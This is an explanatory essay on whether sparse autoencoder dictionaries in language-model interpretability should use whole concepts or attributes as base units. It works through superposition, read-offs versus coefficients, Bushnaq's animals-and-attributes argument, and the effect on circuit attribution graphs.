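# Attributes or whole concepts as the base units of sparse autoencoder dictionaries

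## What is a feature dictionary, and what could its base units be?

A feature dictionary is a list of directions that researchers use to break down the internal state of a neural network. When a language model processes the word "elephant", each of its layers produces a long vector of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to rewrite such vectors as sums of a few meaningful pieces. Often more than one sum works. The vector for "elephant" may equal a single "elephant" direction and also equal some amount of "large" plus some amount of "grey", "long-nosed" and so on, and both sums can be exact. Researchers disagree about whether the network itself works with the whole concept or its attributes, and some doubt that it has to be only one. The choice matters because a dictionary's base units, the pieces it leaves undivided, become the vocabulary for every later explanation of the network.

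### Activations and directions

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network holds at one layer for one input. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) uses Pythia-70M, a small language model whose activations have 512 entries, and the larger Pythia-410M, whose activations have 1,024. A direction is a unit vector in the same space as the activations that someone interprets as representing something, such as "furry".

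The individual entries of the vector, called neurons in some layers, would be the easiest directions to study, but they often don't have a single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Directions that combine several entries can come closer to having one meaning. In the best-known example, from word embeddings, subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as if gender had its own direction.

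Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, turned this pattern into a definition. A representation is linear if each feature has its own direction w and the activation a is the sum of those directions, weighted by the features' values f:

a = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

The values can depend on the input text in complicated, non-linear ways. Only the last step, from values to activation, has to be a sum. Elhage and colleagues add that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what we choose as the features. This caveat explains most of the difficulty with the elephant example, where the activation is a weighted sum whether the features are concepts or attributes.

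Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, or any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They used the third but warned against getting attached to it. It doesn't obviously help settle whether the base units are attributes or whole concepts, since a large enough network could have one neuron for "elephant" and another for "grey". For this dispute, it is more useful to define a feature narrowly, as a scalar variable that the network computes with, whether or not any dictionary contains it.

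"Scalar" is a simplification. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) presents features that fill a small subspace rather than a single line. In response, Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, revised the definition in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Under the revised definition, features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling, but they need not be one-dimensional. The elephant problem arises even if every feature is one-dimensional.

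### Superposition

A space of 512 dimensions has at most 512 mutually orthogonal directions, but the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the dimension. A network could therefore hold many more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition. The overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, the projection onto a neighbouring feature's direction is slightly above or below zero even though that neighbouring feature is absent.

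Whether a network stores more features than it has dimensions depends on how often the features occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and then recover them, with a ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero) at the output. When all the features were usually active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

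*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an even smaller example. Three features have directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active with strength 1, projecting onto its direction gives 1 and projecting onto either of the others gives −½. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so recovery is exact. If all three are equally active, their vectors cancel, and no method can distinguish the result from an input with no active features. Superposition works to the extent that such simultaneous activations are rare.

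### The sparse autoencoder

If activations really are sums of a few directions out of a long list, one can try to recover the list from the activations alone. A sparse autoencoder does this with a small network whose single hidden layer is usually much wider than the activation. In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, it has two steps, here with simplified letters:

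Encoder: z = ReLU(E(a − b) + c)

Decoder: â = Dz + b

The encoder matrix E and the offsets b and c turn the activation a into a list of non-negative numbers z. Each number is the coefficient, or weight, of one dictionary entry. The columns of D are the entries' directions, and the reconstruction â is the weighted sum of these directions. Researchers call an entry of a trained autoencoder a latent. The word is deliberately neutral because, as Shi and colleagues explain, researchers still have to establish whether latents match the network's own features.

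Training adjusts all of these parameters to make the following loss small:

‖a − â‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The other term is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the coefficients multiplied by a constant λ. It pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct each activation from few latents. The penalty is an imperfect proxy for L0, the number of latents with a non-zero coefficient on a given input, because it also shrinks coefficients that should stay large. Gao and colleagues therefore replace it with a TopK rule. The encoder keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero, so the experimenter chooses L0 directly.

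A dictionary's width is its total number of entries, which is different from its L0. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with widths from 512 to 131,072 on a layer of 512 neurons. Gao and colleagues used widths of up to 16 million on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4.

A dictionary can have low error and low L0 without having a sensible set of units. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly by having an entry for every possible activation, but it would reveal no structure. The loss also doesn't measure what the network later does with the activation. Because it depends on how many entries are active, it isn't neutral between one "elephant" latent and a handful of attribute latents.

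### Coefficients and read-offs

A coefficient is easy to confuse with a read-off, which is the number that a probe or a circuit gets by projecting the activation onto a direction. (A circuit is a part of the network that reads certain directions, computes a result and writes it.) Suppose that the "elephant" and "grey" directions are unit vectors whose inner product is 0.3, and that the activation is exactly the "elephant" direction. A dictionary with both entries can rebuild the activation with coefficients of 1 on "elephant" and 0 on "grey", whereas the read-offs are 1 and 0.3.

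Both pairs of numbers are correct. Coefficients are the weights in a particular sum that equals the activation, so they may change if the other dictionary entries change. A read-off depends only on the activation and one direction, so a sum weighted by read-offs need not equal the activation. In the example, that sum is the "elephant" direction plus 0.3 of "grey", a vector about 13% too long. Coefficients and read-offs are guaranteed to agree only when the directions are orthogonal.

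Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, put the same distinction in general form by splitting the linear representation hypothesis in two. Linear representation says that the activation is a weighted sum of the features' directions. Linear accessibility says that a linear probe can recover each feature's value. If the probe for feature i is a vector pᵢ, its read-off is

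pᵢ·a = fᵢ(pᵢ·wᵢ) + Σ fⱼ(pᵢ·wⱼ), summing over all j other than i

and everything after the plus sign is interference. The probe vector needn't equal the direction that the feature contributes to the sum. In one of their illustrations the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, yet both read-offs are exact, because the "cat" probe is orthogonal to the "happy" direction and the "happy" probe to the "cat" direction.

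A model needs more dimensions to make features accessible to linear probes than to represent them. If at most k of m features are active at once, a non-linear decoder can recover all the values from a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k). Garg and colleagues prove that linear probes need a number that grows almost with the square of k, so doubling the number of simultaneously active features requires nearly four times as many dimensions.

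Circuits depend heavily on read-offs, since a layer begins by taking linear projections of its input. A sparse autoencoder's encoder also starts from projections, but it discards most of them. With TopK at k = 1 and an encoder that projects onto the two directions in the example, the 1 for "elephant" survives and the 0.3 for "grey" becomes 0. A circuit that reads "grey" still receives 0.3. That value could be interference, or it could represent the fact that elephants are grey. We can't tell which from the geometry, but we might be able to tell from how the network uses the value. Whether one dictionary can cover both a thousand animals and the attributes they share depends on this difference between coefficient and read-off.

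### Composition and superposition

The choice between concepts and attributes has a simpler cousin, which Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, lays out with coloured shapes that he borrows from a 1989 paper by Thorpe on neural coding. One code has a unit for every pair: a unit for red squares, another for red circles, another for blue squares. The alternative has a unit for each colour and a unit for each shape, and a red square switches on two of them. The pair code is a composed representation and the code with separate parts is a factored one. (Olah's own term for the factored code is "compositional", because its units combine. In a composed representation the combining has already happened.)

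With ten colours and ten shapes, the composed code needs 100 units and the factored code needs 20. The gap widens with each further property. For example, adding ten sizes would raise the totals to 1,000 and 30.

The factored and composed codes also differ on attribute pairs absent from training. If the network was trained on green squares and red triangles but no green triangles, the factored code can still represent a green triangle as "green" plus "triangle", and any circuit that uses "green" will respond to it. The composed code has no unit for green triangles until training creates one, and nothing learned about other green things carries over automatically.

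Olah points to two things that the pair code can do and the factored code can't. First, a single later neuron reading the pair code can fire for black circles and white triangles but not for black triangles or white circles. No weighted sum of the factored code can do this, because the two wanted pairs' scores always add up to the same total as the two unwanted pairs' scores. Second, the pair code can represent a red circle and a blue square at the same time. The factored code can't distinguish that scene from a blue circle with a red square, because both switch on "red", "blue", "circle" and "square". *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) treats this kind of gap as general, arguing that the success of feature-vector methods is incomplete until researchers know whether and how networks combine the vectors into relationships.

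Olah points out that people use the phrase "distributed representation" for both composition, where an object is spread over several meaningful units, and superposition, where unrelated things share the same neurons. Nothing described so far is superposition. The two compete for the available patterns of neuron activity. For example, four on-off neurons have 16 possible patterns. They can represent 16 coloured shapes if only one ever appears at a time, but only four features that combine freely, because those combinations use all 16 patterns. Composition and superposition can be mixed when only a few features combine at once, which is the sparse case again. For the elephant, this suggests that whole-animal features can be packed far more tightly than attribute features, because many animals seldom appear at once, while each animal has several attributes.

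### Three questions that are easy to run together

People who ask whether "elephant" or "grey" is the right unit may be asking which description is shortest, which is easiest to read, or which variables the network's circuits use, and these questions can have different answers.

A description can be short because the dictionary is small or because each input is a sum of few entries. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) studies the tradeoff between the two for activations that are exact sums of at most K entries. According to the informal version of its theorem, if the entries occur in sufficiently rich combinations, a dictionary with even one entry fewer that still describes every input perfectly must use twice as many entries on some input. The coloured shapes show the same tradeoff, since going from 100 units to 20 raises the number of active units from one to two. Which description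 is shorter depends on how much weight one gives to width (the size of the dictionary) relative to L0 (the number of active units).

Readability depends on the reader, who may be a person or a language model standing in for one. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model describe each latent from text on which it was active, then scored how well the description predicted the latent's activity on other text. Because each latent is scored separately, a dictionary of animals and a dictionary of attributes could both do well. A description can also score highly while missing that a latent stands for a combination. Gao and colleagues cite a latent that was active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", for which a description covering every "stop" still scored highly. Readability also doesn't follow from linearity. In the discussion under *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*,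 an essay on the forum LessWrong, its author calls the two logically independent.

Bricken and colleagues were agnostic about whether networks are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though finding similar features in separately trained models inclined them to think that features have some existence beyond a single model. Being able to read a value from a network doesn't settle whether its circuits use that value. Olah's pair code has no unit for red, but a linear probe can predict "red" from it by adding up the units for red squares, red circles and the rest, and he doesn't think the code should count as having a "red" feature. Shi and colleagues likewise rank a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of evidence. To show that a network uses a feature, they ask for an intervention that changes the feature and moves the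 network's behaviour through the pathway in question.

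## Can one dictionary hold both the animals and their attributes?

A dictionary can easily contain both an "elephant" entry and a "grey" entry, but it is harder to make the coefficients on both equal the values that the network's circuits read. The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq argues that in some networks no dictionary can do this. He posted the argument as a short note in April or early May 2025, and it appears in *All of Lucius Bushnaq's Comments + Replies*, LessWrong's running collection of his comments. Several readers challenged the argument, and their objections help show what it depends on.

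### Three assumptions

Bushnaq lists three assumptions that interpretability researchers often make about a network's features. In the notation used so far, they are:

1. Each feature is a scalar, so its value on a given input is a single number fᵢ.
2. Each feature is linearly readable. Projecting the activation onto the feature's direction gives roughly its value: fᵢ ≈ wᵢ·a.
3. The activation is the sum of all the features' directions, weighted by their values: a = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

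He thinks many people believe the third assumption follows from the first two, or even from the second alone. He calls it the assumption that features form a "basis", a word he uses loosely to include dictionaries with more entries than dimensions.

When there are more directions than dimensions, knowing that every feature can be read from the activation doesn't tell us that the features add up to it. The mistake is easy to make because the inference is valid when the directions are perpendicular and there are as many of them as dimensions. People may also be thinking of the opposite inference, that if features add up to the activation, each can be read from it. Elhage and colleagues argue that if features contribute to the activation as directions in a sum, a neuron in the next layer can select one of them and respond to it consistently, which is true up to interference.

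The second and third assumptions correspond to what Garg and colleagues call linear accessibility and linear representation, and other formal work also separates them. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) defines features as linearly represented with interference ε if each has a read-off vector whose product with the activation is always within ε of the feature's value. It contrasts this with a weaker condition, which only requires a linear boundary between inputs that have the feature and inputs that don't. The weaker condition isn't enough for a network to compute with features easily. Two features can each satisfy it, even with perpendicular read-off vectors, while "both" and "either" can't be read linearly. Under the stricter condition, two neurons can read the two features, and their outputs then represent "both" and "either" linearly. This is good reason to think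 circuits need something like Bushnaq's second assumption, but not obviously the third. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) also states the sum and the read-off as separate conditions.

### A thousand animals in fifty dimensions

To show that the third assumption can fail while the others hold, Bushnaq imagines a language model with a thousand animal features, such as "elephant", "giraffe" and "parrot". Each feature is zero on most inputs and has its own direction, and all thousand directions lie in a fifty-dimensional subspace of the activations. Fifty attribute directions, such as furriness, size and length of tail, span the same subspace, so each animal can also be described by its values on the fifty attributes.

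Some of the model's circuits use the animal directions, for example to look up facts about elephants or parrots. Others use the attribute directions, and one of these might implement the rule that a furry animal in the room could bother people with allergies. Some circuits that use attribute directions have nothing to do with animals, since the model uses the same "size" direction for houses and economies. The animals and the attributes are therefore both features in the narrow sense, because the network computes with them.

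Let f and w stand for the animals' values and directions, and g and u for the attributes'. If the attribute directions are perpendicular, which keeps the arithmetic simple, there are two exact ways of writing the activation:

a = f₁w₁ + … + f₁₀₀₀w₁₀₀₀

a = g₁u₁ + … + g₅₀u₅₀

On an input about an elephant, the upper sum has one non-zero term and the lower sum has up to fifty. The third assumption requires a single sum over all 1,050 features. The animal features and the attribute features each add up to the activation a, so the combined sum is 2a. Oliver Clive-Griffin, a commenter, asked whether the central point was that the reconstruction would be twice as large as it should be, and Bushnaq confirmed this.

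The example shows that features can all be scalars and linearly readable without summing to the activation. Bushnaq made the example up, so it doesn't show whether real language models are like this. He guesses that the second assumption is mostly correct and the other two are false, though he calls this a "dumb guess". He expects cases like the animals to be very common because a language model seems to contain a great many circuits, and he sees little reason for all of them to share one basis.

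### The same problem with three directions

Logan Riggs, another commenter, restated the example with a few animals, including a bunny, and two attributes, "cute" and "furry". With numbers attached, one animal is enough to show the problem. Let

cute = (1, 0), furry = (0, 1), bunny = (0.8, 0.6)

All three are unit vectors. When the input is a bunny, the activation is (0.8, 0.6). Projecting it onto the three directions gives read-offs of 1 for "bunny", 0.8 for "cute" and 0.6 for "furry". Here is what happens with various choices of coefficients:

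| Coefficients | bunny | cute | furry | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal only | 1 | 0 | 0 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Attributes only | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| All three read-offs | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | (1.6, 1.2) |
| Half of each read-off | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | (0.8, 0.6) |

Adding all three read-offs gives (1.6, 1.2), twice the original activation of (0.8, 0.6). By the usual measure of reconstruction error, an autoencoder that output this sum would do no better than one that output (0, 0), since both are equally far from the original.

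Bushnaq points out that halving the read-offs corrects the sum. He accepts that a dictionary can contain all 1,050 directions, and claims only that their coefficients can't equal the feature values. In the halved version, the coefficient on "bunny" is 0.5, while a circuit that reads the "bunny" direction gets 1.

No other exact reconstruction works either. If the coefficient on "bunny" is t, then the coefficients on "cute" and "furry" must be 0.8(1 − t) and 0.6(1 − t). The "bunny" coefficient is right only at t = 1 and the attribute coefficients only at t = 0, so getting either right sets the other to zero. A better encoder can't help, because it can only choose t. Riggs had suggested that a sufficiently flexible encoder could combine the two descriptions, though in a "horribly convoluted" way. Bushnaq replied that the problem would remain even with arbitrary encoder functions and a magical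 ability to pick the right ones.

Riggs also raised the case of an unusually cute bunny, where mixing the two kinds of entry looks attractive. Suppose the activation is (1, 0.6), which is "bunny" plus 0.2 of "cute". A dictionary with all three entries can describe this briefly and readably with coefficients of 1, 0.2 and 0. The read-offs are 1.16, 1 and 0.6. The coefficient of 0.2 on "cute" measures how much cuter this bunny is than a standard bunny. Someone might well want to know that, but the "cute" circuit in this example doesn't use the 0.2, because it receives the total, 1.

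Giving up unit-length entries resolves the mismatch on paper. If every entry in the dictionary is half as long, so that "bunny" becomes (0.4, 0.3), "cute" becomes (0.5, 0) and "furry" becomes (0, 0.5), then the original coefficients of 1, 0.8 and 0.6 rebuild the bunny exactly. This is allowed because, as Garg and colleagues stress, reading and writing vectors don't have to be the same. But they also identify the main requirement for features to be both represented and accessible linearly: each feature's writing vector must be nearly perpendicular to the other features' probes. The half-length dictionary fails that requirement. When a circuit reads "bunny" from the rebuilt activation, 0.5 comes from the "bunny" entry, 0.32 from "cute" and 0.18 from "furry". The total is right, but half of it comes from the wrong entries, and a circuit diagram drawn with this dictionary would show all three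 connections.

### Interference and the factor of twenty

The bunny overlaps heavily with both of its attributes because there are only two dimensions. In fifty dimensions, a typical overlap is much smaller. The squares of a unit vector's projections onto fifty perpendicular axes add up to 1, so they average 1/50. The squared projection onto a randomly chosen direction has the same average, so the typical inner product between two random unit vectors in fifty dimensions is about 1/√50, or 0.14, which is also the size of interference that Bushnaq gives.

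On an elephant input, then, the read-off for "elephant" is 1 and the read-off for "parrot" is about 0.14 or −0.14, although no parrot is present. This is why the second assumption includes the word "roughly", and the approximation here is quite loose. If the thousand directions were random, the animal closest to the elephant would typically have a read-off of around 0.45. Directions that encode attributes aren't random, and a horse and a donkey would presumably be closer still.

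The errors also add up when several animals are active. With eight animals in the same context, each read-off includes interference from the other seven, and seven overlaps of 0.14 sum to about 1, as large as the signal, if they all have the same sign. Bushnaq says that even with random directions, only on the order of √50 features can be active at once, and fewer if the network also has to compute with them. This fits Garg and colleagues' result that the number of dimensions needed for linear reading grows almost as the square of the number of active features.

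Interference matters even more when someone tries to rebuild the activation from the read-offs. Suppose that a has length 1, that the thousand animal directions are evenly spread over the fifty dimensions, and that we use every raw read-off as a coefficient:

(w₁·a)w₁ + (w₂·a)w₂ + … + (w₁₀₀₀·a)w₁₀₀₀

Because the directions are evenly spread, the sideways parts cancel and the result points along a. Its length is the sum of the squared read-offs, (w₁·a)² + … + (w₁₀₀₀·a)². We can find this length by summing it over fifty perpendicular choices of a. Each animal direction has length 1, so its squared projections onto the fifty axes add up to 1, and the total for all the animals is 1,000. The even spread gives each axis an equal share, 1,000/50 = 20, so the raw read-offs rebuild the activation twenty times too large. On an elephant input, the "elephant" entry contributes 1 of the 20, and the entries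 for the 999 absent animals contribute the other 19.

So the sum over animals gives the right activation only if an encoder sets the small read-offs to zero. A sparse autoencoder's encoder can do this, for example by doubling each read-off, subtracting 1 and applying the ReLU. The elephant's read-off of 1 stays at 1, and any read-off below 0.5 becomes 0. If no other animal overlaps with the elephant by more than 0.5, the reconstruction is exact.

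The attributes cause a different problem, because a cutoff that removes an elephant's spurious read-off for "parrot" would usually remove its value for "grey" as well. The elephant's fifty attribute values are its projections onto fifty perpendicular axes, so their squares add up to 1 and their typical size is also 0.14. Its value for "grey" may therefore be no larger than its read-off for "parrot".

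Each entry in a sparse autoencoder has its own offset, so the cutoff could be high for animals and zero for attributes. (Attributes with negative values would need two entries, such as "large" and "small", because coefficients can't be negative.) The encoder would then give the correct values for the animal and all of its attributes, but the decoder would produce twice the activation. Setting small read-offs to zero reduces the factor of twenty to one without losing anything, because an absent parrot's true value is zero. To remove the factor of two, the dictionary has to give wrong readings of values that some circuit uses.

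### Is it just a larger dictionary?

A dictionary of a thousand animals in fifty dimensions already has far more entries than dimensions, which sparse autoencoders are supposed to handle. Joseph Miller asked why adding the attributes doesn't simply make it "an even more overcomplete basis". Bushnaq answered "Nope. Try it out" and said that anyone who splits the activation into 1,050 pieces will find that the coefficients can't equal the feature values.

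The commenter chanind developed the objection further. A dictionary with more entries than dimensions always allows infinitely many exact sums, so the existence of alternatives can't itself be the problem. Compressed sensing, which recovers sparse signals from a small number of measurements, gives conditions for finding the right sum anyway. If each activation is a sum of a few features, penalising large coefficients can pick out those features. On this view, the same method should work for a dictionary that contains both animals and attributes.

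One of Bushnaq's two answers was that the animals are sparse but the attributes are not. An elephant has a size, a colour, a furriness and a tail length, so its description in terms of all 1,050 features has up to 51 non-zero values. The activation supplies only fifty numbers, which aren't enough to determine 51 coefficients, even for someone who knows exactly which entries are active. Bushnaq allows that the attributes could still be sparse in the sense of being inactive on most text, if the network rarely uses the animal subspace. That wouldn't reduce the number active on an elephant.

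His other answer, that the coefficients can't match what probes and circuits read, is more fundamental because it holds even for sparse attributes. The bunny has only two attributes, and its sum still doubles. Compressed sensing assumes that the activation is the weighted sum of the true feature values. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* states explicitly that there is a well-behaved matrix A with one column per feature, and a sparse list of non-negative values z for each input, such that the activation a equals Az. But if A contains all 1,050 directions and z contains the values that the circuits read, then Az is 2a. The true z therefore isn't a solution to the equation in the recovery theorems, so those theorems can't be used to find it.

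They would still find the sparsest exact sum, which for an elephant is the "elephant" direction alone. "Grey" would then have a coefficient of zero, as with the TopK autoencoder at k = 1, even though some circuits use that direction.

Chanind then asked whether Bushnaq was only describing superposition noise, which dictionary learning can tolerate in small amounts. The suspicion is reasonable because the sizes are similar, but noise is a departure from a feature's true value. If a circuit depends on the 0.14 it reads from "grey" when an elephant is present, 0.14 is the true value and a coefficient of zero is the error. This argument depends on such circuits existing. If nothing in the network read the attributes, the animal dictionary would be complete, and the attribute read-offs would be a by-product of the geometry.

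### Animals with something of their own

So far, each elephant has been represented only by its attributes. Chanind and another commenter, Adam Newgas, objected that such a network has no separate representation of an elephant, so only the attributes would be real units. Bushnaq replied that the example doesn't depend on this detail. He proposed a variant in which the thousand animals occupy a hundred dimensions. Fifty hold the attributes as before, and in the other fifty each animal has a random direction that works as a label. He expected the same problem to arise because he thought it depended on the directions having a meaningful, non-random geometry that circuits use. He offered no calculation, but it is easy to try one on the bunny.

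Add a third dimension for the bunny's label, and let

cute = (1, 0, 0), furry = (0, 1, 0), bunny = (0.48, 0.36, 0.8)

The bunny direction still has length 1. Its read-offs are now 1 for "bunny", 0.48 for "cute" and 0.36 for "furry". Using them as coefficients gives (0.96, 0.72, 0.8). The attribute part is doubled as before, but the label part is correct because only the "bunny" entry contributes to it. Halving the coefficients no longer works because it would also halve the label part. The only exact solution has a coefficient of 1 on "bunny" and 0 on both attributes. A dictionary of animals and attributes therefore still can't match all the read-offs, but this time the mismatches have to be on "cute" and "furry".

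However, the variant also allows a dictionary that the original example didn't, in which the label alone, (0, 0, 1), replaces the whole "bunny" direction. The three entries are then perpendicular, the coefficients are 0.8 for the label, 0.48 for "cute" and 0.36 for "furry", and the sum is exact. Every coefficient equals the corresponding read-off. This is essentially the dictionary that chanind had in mind, with one entry for each attribute and one for each animal's label. If the network's circuits identify bunnies by the label, one dictionary can contain both kinds of unit and Bushnaq's third assumption holds, at least in this small case. With a thousand labels in fifty dimensions, the encoder would again have to remove interference between the labels.

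If the circuits read the whole "bunny" direction instead, the problem returns. They receive a value of 1, but no entry in the label dictionary has that coefficient. The label contributes 0.64 of the value, and the two attributes together contribute 0.36.

A trained network might read either an animal's label or its whole direction, depending on which animals it has to tell apart. In the full variant, suppose that an animal's label and its attributes contribute equally to the length of its vector. Reading the label alone gives about 0.71 for the right animal and typically 0.10 for a wrong one. If different animals' attributes are as unrelated as random vectors, reading the whole direction works better, because it gives 1 for the right animal and still about 0.10 for a wrong one. But a horse and a donkey have nearly the same attributes, so the label distinguishes them better, and a circuit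 that often had to tell them apart might come to rely on the label.

Chanind described how training could produce the first outcome. A circuit that needs only the elephant label might read the label plus some grey, because training included no pink elephants, so nothing pushed the circuit to drop the grey. The more reliably animals appear with their usual attributes, the less pressure circuits are under to read the label alone.

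## How does the choice change what a circuit looks like?

Researchers often draw a circuit as a graph, with a node for each dictionary entry and an edge wherever an entry affects the value that the circuit reads. The choice of dictionary determines how many edges there are. Suppose a circuit reads along the direction r, and the dictionary rebuilds the activation a as a sum of entries with directions dᵢ and coefficients zᵢ. Projecting that sum onto r splits the read-off into one contribution per entry:

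r·a = z₁(r·d₁) + z₂(r·d₂) + z₃(r·d₃) + …

Each term is the strength of one edge. The terms add up to the same total for every exact dictionary, but one dictionary may produce a single edge and another fifty.

### Counting the edges

Suppose the input is about an elephant and two circuits read from Bushnaq's animal space. The fact circuit reads the "elephant" direction and looks up a fact about elephants, such as where they live. The size circuit reads the "size" direction and helps determine whether something would fit through a door.

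With the animal dictionary, "elephant" has a coefficient of 1 and every other entry has 0. The fact circuit has one edge, with strength 1. The size circuit also has one edge from "elephant", with strength equal to the elephant's value for size.

Under the attribute dictionary, the size circuit again has one edge, from "size", because the attribute directions are perpendicular. The fact circuit now has fifty edges. Each edge is the elephant's value for an attribute multiplied by the overlap between that attribute's direction and the "elephant" direction. That overlap equals the value, so each edge is the value squared, and the fifty squares add up to 1. If all fifty values have the same magnitude, each edge contributes 2% of the read-off.

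The half-and-half dictionary contains all 1,050 directions and halves every coefficient. The fact circuit gets 0.5 from "elephant" and 0.01 from each attribute, so it has 51 edges. The size circuit gets half of its value from "size" and half from "elephant". The "bunny" circuit from earlier had three edges, and a circuit that reads "cute" would get 0.4 from "cute" and 0.4 from "bunny". Each of these circuits has more than one edge even though it reads a single dictionary direction. Bushnaq considers this worse than either pure dictionary because every circuit looks messy.

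| Dictionary | Fact circuit, elephant input | Size circuit, elephant input | Fact circuit, any input | Size circuit, any input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Attributes | 50 | 1 | 50 | 1 |
| Half and half | 51 | 2 | 51 | 1,001 |

(The last two columns count the edges needed to describe the circuit in general, leaving out interference.)

Researchers routinely make large graphs manageable by pruning negligible edges. Removing any one of these fifty edges would lower the read-off by only 2%, but they are all the same size, so a cutoff that removes one removes them all. Keeping an arbitrary few wouldn't reliably distinguish the elephant from other animals. If every animal has each attribute at either +0.14 or −0.14, at random, ten attributes allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Among a thousand animals, about one other will therefore match the elephant on any ten attributes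 we choose, and a diagram with only those ten edges would describe that animal's fact circuit equally well.

Attributes that contribute equally are the worst case. If an elephant's size and trunk supplied most of the read-off, a few edges would describe the fact circuit reasonably well. We don't know how even these contributions are in real models. Pruning the half-and-half graph is riskier because the result looks complete. A 5% cutoff deletes all fifty attribute edges and leaves a single edge from "elephant". The pruned graph then looks like the one from the animal dictionary, but it is missing half of the read-off.

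### One input or the whole model

On the elephant input alone, the animal dictionary seems best because it gives each circuit one edge. But describing what the size circuit does in general takes all thousand edges into it, which amount to a table with a value for each animal. The table would also need entries for houses and economies, which share the "size" direction. Unlike the description "this circuit reads size", it would give no prediction for an animal that the dictionary lacks.

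Tracing more inputs one at a time doesn't fix this by itself. A researcher who traced the size circuit on a thousand prompts, each about a different animal, would get a thousand simple graphs with no edge in common. The researcher would still have to notice that the edges are strong for elephants and whales and weak for mice.

The distinction between the two kinds of graph matters in practice because the best-known tool for drawing circuits works on one prompt at a time. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trace how a language model arrives at its next word. They use the latents of a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but imitates a layer's computation, and call the result an attribution graph. Each edge's value is the source latent's coefficient multiplied by a weight, much like the terms in the sum above, and the edges into a latent add up to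 its input.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, because about a hundred latents are active at each token (a word or piece of a word). Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph to the parts that most influence the output. Their default settings remove about nine nodes in ten and lose 20% of the behaviour explained, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain. Pruning this much depends on a few nodes having most of the influence. In the fact circuit with fifty equal attributes, keeping 80% of the read-off would require forty edges.

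Ameisen and colleagues also tried to describe connections that hold across all prompts, using the fixed part of each edge, which is the inner product between what one latent writes and what a later latent reads. They ran into interference, because two latents that are never active together can still have a large inner product, even though this connection never affects what the model does. Many of the strongest connections of a latent that promotes names of games had no clear relation to games.

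The animal space has the same difficulty. The "parrot" direction typically has an overlap of 0.14 with both the "elephant" direction, which the fact circuit reads, and the "size" direction. The weight into the fact circuit is interference, which a threshold can remove, and the weight into the size circuit is the parrot's actual size, but nothing about the weights distinguishes them.

To remove interference, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each weight by a measure of how strongly the two latents are active together:

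weight × E[source × target] / E[target]

where E is the average over many inputs. Many more of the game latent's top connections then made sense. They warn that the correction leans heavily on the activity statistics, so that some extremely small weights end up near the top, and that it handles inhibition poorly.

In the animal example, the correction would delete the edge from "parrot" to the elephant fact circuit, because parrots and elephants seldom appear together. It would keep an edge to the size circuit from every animal large enough to activate that circuit. Those edges are real, so no statistical correction should remove them. A single edge could replace them only if the dictionary had a "size" entry.

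### Does it matter if the effects add up?

One essay claimed that decomposing a single layer's activations in isolation is likely to find features of the activations and miss the features of the model. One of its examples was a network that reads colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder trained on the network's activations would learn "red square", "red circle", "blue square" and "blue circle", because this requires one active latent per object instead of two. Some commenters on the essay argued that this problem is overstated.

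A commenter replied that the choice makes no real difference. Every red thing in this network is a red square or a red circle, so adding the effects of the "red square" and "red circle" latents on a later circuit gives the effect of "red". The commenter thought that a model has its own language anyway, and that the job of interpretability is to translate it into ours. In the commenter's view, people need readable concepts, and knowing which concepts a model represents would already be a huge achievement, even without knowing exactly how the model divides them up.

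The arithmetic is correct, and a linear probe uses the same addition to read "red" from Olah's pair code. Addition also works from attributes to whole objects, because the fifty attribute edges add up to the elephant read-off.

To recover an attribute's effect by adding up the effects of whole-concept latents, one has to know which latents to add. For latents such as "red square", the names show which ones to include. With a thousand animals, the effect of "size" is a sum weighted by each animal's size, and nobody knows those weights before finding the size direction. The sum also omits any combination for which the dictionary has no latent.

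The essay's reply to the commenter was that the same defence would justify using the network's raw neurons. Neurons reproduce the activation perfectly, whereas a sparse autoencoder always leaves some error. Every feature is also some combination of neurons, so the neurons contain the right features "broken down differently", the commenter's phrase for what sparse autoencoders find. On this view, the whole job of a decomposition is to work out the model's features from how later layers use the activation. If people have to do this afterwards, decomposing the activations alone hasn't succeeded.

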